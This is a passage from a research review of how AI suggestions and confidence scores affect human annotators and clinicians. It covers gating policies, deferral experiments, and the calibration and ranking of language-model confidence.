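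In both cases, people underused good suggestions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same pattern with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Showing annotators a probability gives them the information they need to judge a suggestion, but doesn't ensure that they use it well.

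### The same annotators with a stronger model

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment. To see what a better model would change, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky scored 5,000 of the statements using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with web access. They then combined its scores with the curve from the first group.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
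| AI labels everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Annotators label everything and see every probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of items between AI and annotators | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of items that go to annotators in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the older model, people who saw every score were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but with the newer one they would be 3.4 points less accurate than the AI. The best division of statements between people and the AI still sends about one in seven to a person, but this adds less than half a point of accuracy because most of those statements have scores where people are barely better than the AI.

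The estimates assume that people would respond to "80%" from Sol as they did to "80%" from GPT-4o. They also depend on the reference labels. The team checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 the reference label was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. Sol's real accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and the small remaining benefit from people is uncertain.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

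People who want annotators to answer first are more worried about anchoring than about lost information. Under their policy, the suggestion on an item can't influence the annotator's first answer to that item. The policy also gives the organisation a steady supply of unaided answers, which it can use to measure whether suggestions help.

The clearest benefit is protection against wrong suggestions. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the guilt of defendants from witness statements. Participants saw an assessment from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them first. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, the AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and the analysis focused on the third. The design therefore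 tests how much harm a wrong suggestion does, but not whether answering first improves accuracy overall.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of AI output affected 19 veterinary radiologists from Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a probability for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw its output immediately, and eight saw it after giving provisional answers, which they could then change.

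The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output later changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Their final answers matched the AI's on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw its output from the start. This gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about them. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

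The flags noticeably influenced radiologists. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored just above the 60% threshold and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. Those who answered before seeing it reported 40% and 25%. Since they changed so few answers afterward, their 15-point gap probably reflects real differences between the findings. The other 13 points of the 28-point gap are a reasonable estimate of the flag's effect.

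That pull both improved and reduced accuracy. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were more accurate when it was right (96%, against 94% for those who answered first) and less accurate when it was wrong (62%, against 66%). Across all findings, they were right 91% of the time and those who answered first 90%, a difference the experiment was too small to confirm. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so radiologists who ignored it were usually more likely to lose accuracy than to gain it.

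### Following less often or choosing better

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion could improve accuracy by stopping people from following the AI too often, or by helping them see which suggestions are worth following. Guo and colleagues separated these effects in data from a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

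The reanalysis compares people's actual score with three others. One is the score from always using the person's own answer or always using the AI's, whichever is better. Another is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case. The last is the best score that this decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real people did. Guo and colleagues then define

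reliance loss = (ideal score − best score at the same rate of following) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at the same rate of following − actual score) / possible gain

The possible gain is the ideal score minus the score of the better of the two fixed strategies. Suppose the better fixed strategy scores 70, the ideal is 80, the best score at people's actual rate of following is 78, and people score 72. Reliance loss is (80 − 78)/10, or 20%, and discrimination loss is (78 − 72)/10, or 60%. These people mostly need help deciding which suggestions to follow, and changing how often they follow them would recover little.

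People who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought the rate at which they followed the AI closer to the ideal, but did not make them better at choosing when to follow it. Similarly, the different displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* changed how often people took the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

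Asking people to answer before seeing the model's label may only make them less likely to switch to that label. If so, the rule from the wildlife photographs implies that answering first helps when the model is less accurate than the annotators and does harm when it is more accurate, as it was for the veterinary radiologists. An organisation whose model is more accurate than its annotators would then need a reason other than accuracy to require a first answer.

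### Keeping human labels independent

One such reason is that the organisation wants to use the human labels to check a model. If annotators have seen the model's answer, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business problems, addresses this with "staged unblinding". Annotators write at least three grading criteria before they see a model's attempt at a problem. They then grade the attempt against their own criteria before seeing the automated criteria and scores they are meant to check.

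Duolingo, the language-learning company, took a similar approach when it relabelled short texts in 11 languages. Its annotators decide what a sentence implies about the speaker, such as whether they are an adult or a vegetarian, so that the characters in its app say suitable things. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) report in *WhoSaidIt* that annotators saw model output only after making their own judgements, because the team was concerned about anchoring. The team didn't compare this with showing the output immediately, so the project is evidence that the procedure is practical, but not that it produces better labels.

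The team had only one main annotator for each language and couldn't check everything twice. It used a model to find sentences where the model's label conflicted with the old human one, and chose about twice as many of these for relabelling as sentences where the labels matched. After the annotators relabelled them, a senior expert checked a random sample and some of the remaining disagreements. If a case was still unclear, the team kept the annotator's label.

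The model was useful for catching omissions. When the earlier annotators marked an attribute as present, they were nearly always right, but for most attributes they missed many cases, often around half. One annotator overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the guidelines count as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. A suggestion shown after the first answer can still correct such omissions if someone is willing to change the answer.

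Duolingo now uses language models for the routine version of this work, with instructions based on the guidelines its experts refined. A job that took annotators about two weeks now takes about three hours. The independent human labels were most valuable for settling the guidelines and testing the models, and those two tasks required far fewer items than the company needs to label.

### The cost of a second answer

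Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable difference in time between asking radiologists for two answers and asking for one, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. Two answers should still take longer, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase because it had so few participants, some of them several times faster than others. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, and rated it lower for speeding up their work.

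An organisation can reduce the cost by asking for a second answer only where the annotator and the model disagree. For those items, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared letting people see the AI's advice with asking a second person who has not seen it to break the tie, as TikTok does for its uncertain videos. The study used ten sets of yes-or-no judgements from earlier experiments, including skin cancer diagnosis and spotting deepfakes. The tie-break was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points overall.

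On average, in every 1,000 items there were about 340 on which the person and the AI disagreed. The AI was right on 210 of these and the person on 130. The average rates that Berger and colleagues report imply the following results:

| How the organisation settles the 340 disagreements | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Keep the first person's answer | 130 |
| Show that person the AI's answer and let them revise | about 175 |
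| Ask a second person who has not seen the AI's answer | about 210 |
| Accept the AI's answer | 210 |

Showing people the AI's answer adds about 45 correct labels but requires them to look again at 340 items, or seven or eight for each label gained. People accepted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. The tie-break adds about 80 correct labels but needs a second annotator on a third of the items. Accepting the AI's answer on every disagreement does as well as the tie-break on average and takes no extra time. The tie-break is better than the AI alone on some tasks and worse on others, so an organisation should check how they compare on its own tasks before paying for a second annotator.

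The results also depend on who the second annotator is. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When the tie-breaker came from the top group, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first annotators and by 5.6 for the strongest. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom group, it did slightly worse than AI advice. An organisation with a few very good annotators can therefore gain more by giving them the disagreements than by asking everyone to reconsider their own answers.

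## How annotators behave when a suggestion is withheld

Researchers often estimate a gate's effect without running it. They take recorded answers from people who saw suggestions and from people who didn't, and for each item they use the answer that matches what the gate would have done. Giacchetta and colleagues tested the uncertain-only gate this way. The method assumes that people who see a blank, where the system could have made a suggestion but didn't, answer as if the system didn't exist. Giacchetta and colleagues explicitly assume that a person's answer to an item depends only on what the screen shows for that item.

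Medical researchers call the hiding of doubtful predictions "suppression", and much of their evidence assumes that clinicians who are shown no prediction decide as they would without AI. In one study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 scans, once with an AI's help and once without. With help they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings, including 132 where they had been right without the AI and followed it into an error. Hiding the AI's middling scores would have cut those 132 errors to 77 and the total to 265, if clinicians had read the scans with hidden scores as they did in the round without AI. But no clinician read the scans with only those scores hidden. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) also simulated clinicians' decisions in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, and they leave the effect of suppression on real clinicians' trust and reliance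 to future work.

### Clinicians and a model that defers

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The cases were 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the patient probably had it.

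Every clinician first judged three patients without AI. They then judged six more, three of whom had at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. The second group first had to confirm that a deferral didn't mean the AI had predicted that the condition was absent. The gate withheld 28 of the 135 predictions. About 11% of the withheld predictions were right, compared with 91% of the rest.

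These are the results for the 28 predictions:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, where the patient needed one | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, where the patient didn't | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their usual rate but did not reduce missed ones. For patients with pneumonia, clinicians missed treatments about as often when the prediction was withheld as when it wrongly rated pneumonia as unlikely. The increase in missed treatments over the rate without AI was statistically significant, but the 7-point gap in accuracy was not.

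The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the extra missed treatments. The result also looks better on diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had preregistered as their main outcome. Clinicians' diagnoses were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. Clinicians still leaned towards "no" when predictions were withheld, as missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false ones fell from 28% to 21%, though both changes could be chance. The survey form may partly explain why the treatment and diagnosis results differed. Clinicians had to rate the likelihood of every condition but ticked only the treatments they wanted, so they could leave a condition untreated without deciding anything about it.

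Clinicians still used the predictions they could see when others were withheld. On the other 107 predictions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% among clinicians who saw every prediction, and 83% among those who saw these but had the harmful ones withheld. Across both sets, weighted by size, showing every prediction raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over no AI, and withholding the harmful ones raised it by about 4 points. The gain would have been about 5.5 points if clinicians had answered the withheld items as accurately as they did without AI. Replaying their unaided answers assumes they would, and so would have overstated this gate's benefit by about a third.

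Experience with similar tools may reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when predictions were withheld. Their accuracy was 64% without AI, 52% with predictions shown and 55% with predictions withheld. Among the 78 who had used such a tool, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%, and accuracy with predictions withheld returned to 61%, the same as without AI. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and didn't test it for significance. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, any of which could account for the difference.

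### A gate based on confidence would do worse

In this experiment, Jabbour and colleagues' gate used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which no working system can do. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated model's label is right at least half the time, however unsure the model is, because it would otherwise give the opposite label. A confidence gate would therefore hide at least one right prediction for every wrong one, while their gate hid about one right prediction for every eight wrong ones.

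The study's figures give a rough idea of how hiding predictions affects accuracy. For treatments, showing the mostly right predictions raised accuracy by 5 points over no AI, while showing the mostly wrong ones lowered it by 5 points compared with a blank. By the break-even rule, hiding predictions helps only where fewer than half of them are right, and a calibrated model has no such group. For diagnoses, the gain was 6 points and the loss 9, so hiding predictions helps where fewer than 60% are right. Hiding only the least certain ones would then help slightly.

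These calculations assume the effects are the same for both sets of predictions, although the set that was mostly correct covered conditions that clinicians also judged better on their own. They also assume that hiding a correct prediction only removes the help it would have given. If a blank makes clinicians less likely to treat, hiding a correct "likely" does further harm.

### Why a blank can look like a "no"

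Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and so seemed more likely causes, an effect known as availability bias.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by hiding all three predictions for some patients. If clinicians interpret a hidden prediction as "no", they would still miss more treatments than they do without AI. If visible scores were drawing their attention away, this increase in missed treatments should disappear, because no condition would have a score.

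Older software for reading mammograms, which marks suspicious areas and leaves the rest of the image unmarked, raises the same concern. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that, in women screened in 1996, the software's marks were strongly associated with readers' decisions to recall a woman, both for cancers and for normal cases. But readers will often be suspicious of the same areas as the software, so the association doesn't prove that the absence of a mark reassured them.

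Tasks with several labels per item are especially prone to both effects. A moderator who sees "clickbait, 95%" next to a blank for misleading promotion may think the model has ruled out misleading promotion. When each item has only one question, there is no other suggestion to compare the blank with, which may be why a deferral message improved accuracy on the camera-trap photographs.

Partly blank screens become common as the number of labels grows. If a gate hides each suggestion with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that an item with k labels shows some suggestions and hides others is

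1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a fifth of suggestions are hidden, 48% of items with three labels and 89% of items with ten would show some suggestions but not others. If annotators then miss more violations without raising fewer false alarms, the errors don't cancel out, and a platform that uses the labels to measure how common violations are will underestimate them.

### What a blank gives away

Even an annotator who reasons perfectly shouldn't ignore a blank, because the gate's choice reveals something about the item. Suppose a calibrated model sorts videos as follows (the numbers are invented):

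| Model's view | Share of all videos | Share of these that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confident "no violation" | 90% | 1% |
| Uncertain | 7% | 45% |
| Confident "violation" | 3% | 95% |

Under the confident-only policy, blanks appear on the 7% of videos where the model is uncertain. Of these, 45% break the rule, compared with 6.9% of all videos, so an annotator who reads a blank as "no" has drawn nearly the opposite of the right conclusion. An annotator who understands the policy will look harder at these videos, as its supporters would hope, but may also start to over-report violations. Clinicians in the deferral experiment seemed to take blanks as a sign of difficulty. They rated the affected cases 1.27 on average on a four-point difficulty scale, compared with 1.17 without AI.

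Under the uncertain-only policy, annotators see no suggestion on the 93% of videos where the model is confident. Only 4% of these videos are violations, a lower rate than across all videos. Annotators would soon learn that nearly every video without a suggestion is harmless, and some would stop watching closely. Yet in every 1,000 videos, about 37 violations appear without a suggestion, and the model is confident that about 28 of those break the rule. The policy therefore hides the model's warnings on the clearest violations, which appear among videos that annotators have learned to approve with little checking. If violations and harmless videos were equally common, a missing suggestion would reveal only that the video was probably easy, and the main risk would be less effort.

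Under the uncertain-only policy, an annotator who sees a suggestion knows that the model is unsure, even if the screen doesn't show a confidence figure. This could reduce anchoring, since annotators have a reason to discount the label, but it could also lead them to discount the better suggestions along with the worse ones.

Annotators who work out that suggestions appear only when the model is uncertain know that it is confident about every item without one. When violations are rare, they can usually guess that the model labeled such an item as "no violation". Their labels are therefore a less independent check on the model than they appear to be, which weakens one argument for having people label these items without help.

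With a benefit-based gate, a missing suggestion implies that the annotator is expected to do at least as well alone. If no suggestion appears after a first answer, the annotator may take this as approval and have less reason to reconsider.

### Announcing the gate or keeping it silent

A team could avoid some of these signals by not telling annotators how the gate works, but people who label thousands of items will notice patterns and may interpret them differently. One may decide that a blank means the item is hard, another that it means "no", and a third that the tool is broken. Announcing the rule gives everyone the same explanation, but it also makes the signal clearer.

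Telling people that suggestions are withheld selectively can also affect how they treat the suggestions they do see. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. Each question had two good answers and several bad ones. People answered first, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group received advice on every question. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and showed them "No advice available" on two questions picked at random.

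Everyone received advice on the last two questions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those who had earlier seen questions without advice switched to the AI's answer, compared with 38% of those who always got advice. Among everyone else, the rate was slightly lower for those who had seen questions without advice (68% compared with 73%), but that difference could be chance. The two groups clearly responded differently, so a pilot that reports only an average could miss effects in both.

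Withholding some suggestions seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among experts who sometimes saw a blank instead, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Those who saw blanks also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 points of the difference in acceptance. Another possible cause is the advice that the other experts saw in place of blanks. It told them to switch to the alternative good answer, which was often useless to someone who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that disagreeing with the experts in this way caused the decline, but only 115 people counted as experts.

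Because participants answered before they saw a blank, the experiment can't show how blanks affect the items they appear on. It also had no group that saw blanks without an explanation. Wolczynski and colleagues expect that people would react worse to unexplained blanks, since they may take them for a failure or an arbitrary refusal. The gain from the deferral message on wildlife photographs also favours explaining blanks, but the clinicians missed treatments despite an explicit message and a check that they understood it. Requiring a yes or no for every label, instead of letting annotators leave boxes unticked, might work better than more explanation.

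Hiding some suggestions at random makes a missing suggestion less informative. In the video example, suppose a team using the confident-only policy also hid a tenth of its confident suggestions. The chance that a video shown without a suggestion breaks the rule would fall from 45% to about 22%. The team could also use the randomly hidden suggestions to measure how people answer when a suggestion is missing, and compare those answers with those of a group that never sees suggestions.

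Such a comparison is most needed for the uncertain-only policy. There appears to be no live test of how people label items when a blank means that the model is confident. The blanks shown to clinicians replaced predictions that were nearly all wrong. In the wildlife photographs the blanks fell on uncertain items, and in the finance experiment they fell at random. Giacchetta and colleagues' live experiments used a benefit-based gate.

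## Whether model confidence picks out the right items

A confidence-based gate can only be as good as the confidence score. If the model is often wrong when its confidence is high, or uncertain on items where annotators would do no better, the gate will choose the wrong items for suggestions, regardless of how annotators react when no suggestion is shown.

### Chow's rule, coverage and error

In selective prediction, a model answers some items and abstains on the rest. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the basic rule for when to abstain to C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong label costs e, an abstention costs a, and the model's top label is right with probability p. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. As *Odds Law* (2026) sets out, the model should answer when this is less than a, which means when

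p > 1 − a/e

If a wrong label costs 1, the threshold is simply one minus the cost of abstaining.

In labelling, abstaining usually means paying an annotator, who may also be wrong. Suppose a wrong label costs $2, an annotator's time costs 20 cents per item, and annotators mislabel 10% of items. Abstaining then costs 20 cents in time and 20 cents in expected errors, so the confidence threshold for accepting the model's label is 1 − 0.40/2, or 80%. This threshold assumes that the model's confidence is the true probability that its label is correct, and that annotators are equally accurate on every item. Learning to defer does not need the second assumption.

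Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of items the model answers, and should also reduce the error rate on those items. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that answers every item it would get right before any it would get wrong. If the ideal model is right on 80% of items, it can answer that 80% without an error. At 90% coverage, it also has to answer some items it gets wrong, so its accuracy falls to 80/90, or 89%. Real models do worse, partly because some items are ambiguous and partly because the models' confidence scores rank items in the wrong order.

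### Calibration and ranking

A model that gives every item 80% confidence and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between items. A gate also needs good ranking, meaning that correct labels tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

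A model's confidence can rank items usefully even when it is poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each problem and then tried to solve it. On the 87 problems that were valid and still open, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its probabilities still separated solved from unsolved problems with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The overconfidence is clear, but the ranking result is rough because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

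Recalibration can correct the confidence scores, so a team with these results would learn to read "75% or more" as about 24%. But the usual methods can't improve how the items are ranked. Isotonic regression, which Xu and colleagues used, never moves an item above one that had a higher score, so a team that accepts the top half of items gets essentially the same half before and after recalibration.

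Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, on a standard set of photographs. It improved calibration but hardly changed the trade-off between coverage and error. They also averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks, which improved the trade-off because it changed how the items ranked by confidence. A second model that predicts the first one's mistakes, such as the verifier that Megagon used to choose labels for re-annotation, can also change the ranking.

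### An overconfident model under each policy

In this invented example, a model labels 1,000 items, and the team sets the confidence threshold at 0.8. The model gives 600 items a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.6. It labels only 70% of those 600 correctly, while annotators working alone would label 85% of them correctly. Half of the annotators who would disagree with the model switch to its label when they see "90%".

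| How the team labels the 600 items | Errors if the model were right on 90% | Errors when it is right on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labelling | 60 | 180 |
| Annotators see the model's label and "90%" | 75 | 135 |
| Annotators work alone | 90 | 90 |

Overconfidence reverses the order of the three options, so the uncertain-only policy with automatic labelling goes from best to worst, and nobody looks at its 180 errors. The confident-only policy does less damage, but its suggestions still lead annotators to make 45 errors they would not have made alone, and showing "90%" makes the wrong labels look more reliable than they are.

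The confident-only policy leaves some evidence of the problem. If the labels are yes or no and the annotators' errors are independent of the model's, annotators would overrule the model on 108 items, compared with 66 if it were right on 90%. Annotators who saw no suggestion would disagree with it on 216 items instead of 132, a larger difference that is easier to notice.

Once the team recalibrates, the items that scored 0.9 score 0.7 and fall below the threshold. This prevents the extra errors, but annotators must label all 1,000 items. Suppose the 600 items were a mixture of 300 on which the model is right 95% of the time and 300 on which it is right 45% of the time. No threshold can separate them, because they all have the same score. A score with better ranking could let the team accept the first 300 automatically, with 15 errors.

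### Getting a confidence score from a language model

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), which compares 27 methods in medical consultations, divides the ways of measuring a language model's confidence into three families. The first uses token probabilities, which the model computes for the words or word fragments of its answer. The second, repeated sampling, measures how often the model's answers to the same question agree. The third uses the confidence that the model states when prompted. For example, in the text-labelling tasks of *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the model receives its own label for the tone of a political advertisement in a second prompt and has to give the probability, from 0 to 1, that the label is right.

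Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but they depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured them for the same answers in different contexts, using five small open models and four sets of questions. The average AUROC was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.702, which is better than token probabilities in the first context and worse in the second. A team that uses token probabilities should therefore record them when the model gives its label, instead of calculating them later with a different prompt. Some commercial models don't make them available.

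Repeated sampling works with any model, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question in each run. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases, although the two models were about equally accurate overall. These are old models on unusually hard questions, so the error rates won't apply to routine labelling, but they show that agreement alone does not justify automatic labelling.

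The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (one for a right answer, zero for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, while the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same generation. The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, so these differences don't come from calibration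 alone.

Newer models still differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers and averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on 95% of the 97 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of the 20 it gave with 80% to 89% confidence. A gate with a 90% threshold would therefore help separate Fable 5's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, but would put all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the same group. The test was small, and an audit found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers as wrong, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably less overconfident than these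 figures suggest.

None of the three families is clearly best. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and a form of token probability on 50 science questions and found no reliable difference between them. Xu and colleagues got better results from stated confidence than from agreement. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews research in which stated confidence was close to useless on some items where the model's internal activity still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. A model with poor stated confidence may therefore still contain the information a gate needs, though a team using a commercial model may have no way to reach it.

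### The effects of training

Language models usually have well-calibrated token probabilities after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then train them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that this later training makes calibration much worse. One explanation, from Xiao and colleagues, is "preference collapse", in which the model learns to put nearly all its probability on one answer even when others could also be right. The same process would make repeated answers agree more often without making them more accurate. This fits Ding's results for GPT-4.1, although Ding didn't test the cause.

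*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more overconfident when trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Even before this training, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy on competition problems was over 30 percentage points.

Yet reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), they were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as they reasoned and got worse when the researchers removed steps such as trying alternatives and going back to correct mistakes. Training can therefore raise a model's confidence, while checking its answers makes that confidence more accurate. The net effect differs between models, so a threshold that suits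 one model may not suit its replacement.

### New kinds of items

Calibration also tends to worsen when the items differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested image models on increasingly distorted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The further the images were from those used in training, the less abstaining helped, because the models were confident about more of their mistakes.

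*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares language models' accuracy with their averaged stated confidence, the measure Xu and colleagues used. The average gap was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training in calibration cut these gaps to 9.7 and 18.2 points, so the gap on unfamiliar questions was still almost twice as large.

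A change in the data can also change how much work reaches annotators. In *CHASE* (2026), thresholds chosen on one kind of data no longer gave the intended coverage on another. A moderation team that expects to review 20% of videos might have to review 35%, or only 10%. A drop to 10% is more dangerous if the team labels confident items automatically, because it can look like an improvement when the model is only making more of its mistakes with high confidence.

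### Whether annotators learn to correct the display

Annotators who see an overconfident score might learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately shown whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time.

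| AI's confidence | Right judgements, first 10 rounds | Right judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers described each person's reading of the display with two numbers:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

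Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its stated confidence. Someone who takes the display at face value has a b of zero and a w of one. With the overconfident AI, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose to about 2.8. These averages imply that participants ended up treating a stated confidence of 66% as an even chance that the AI was right. The ideal cut-off was 75%, so they had corrected most, but not all, of the overconfidence.

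Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in that group were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Most of them had learned to ignore the confidence figure instead of learning to invert it.

The experiment made learning unusually easy. The confidence scores ranked the AI's answers so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants also got feedback every time and had no judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's. Annotators, by contrast, rarely find out whether a label was right. Under the confident-only policy, they see only scores above the threshold, so they might learn to trust the model less in general but would have little chance to learn how its accuracy changes with its confidence. If the team later recalibrates the scores or replaces the model,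 annotators who have learned to discount the old scores will discount the new ones too, so it is safer to correct the scores before anyone sees them.

Annotators' confidence in their own answers can still be wrong after the model's scores are corrected. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's self-confidence, such as by asking them to consider why they might be wrong or giving them feedback on their calibration. Better self-assessment reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, but it didn't reduce over-reliance.

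### Groups of items with more confident errors

A threshold can work well on average but badly for one group of items. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which models had learned misleading shortcuts. In one dataset of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lungs also had a chest tube to treat it. A model that learns to look for the tube will miss patients with fluid who haven't been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis.

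Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the worst-served groups less and sometimes lowered their accuracy. On a language task, letting the model abstain on half of the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

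This can happen because a threshold removes uncertain right answers along with uncertain wrong ones. Suppose a model labels 100 videos in an unfamiliar dialect and gets 40 right. It is confident on 60 videos and gets 20 of those right, and it is uncertain on the other 40 and also gets 20 right. If it abstains on the uncertain videos, its accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. Automatic labelling adds the 40 confident errors to the dataset, while the confident-only policy presents them to annotators as the model's most trustworthy suggestions.

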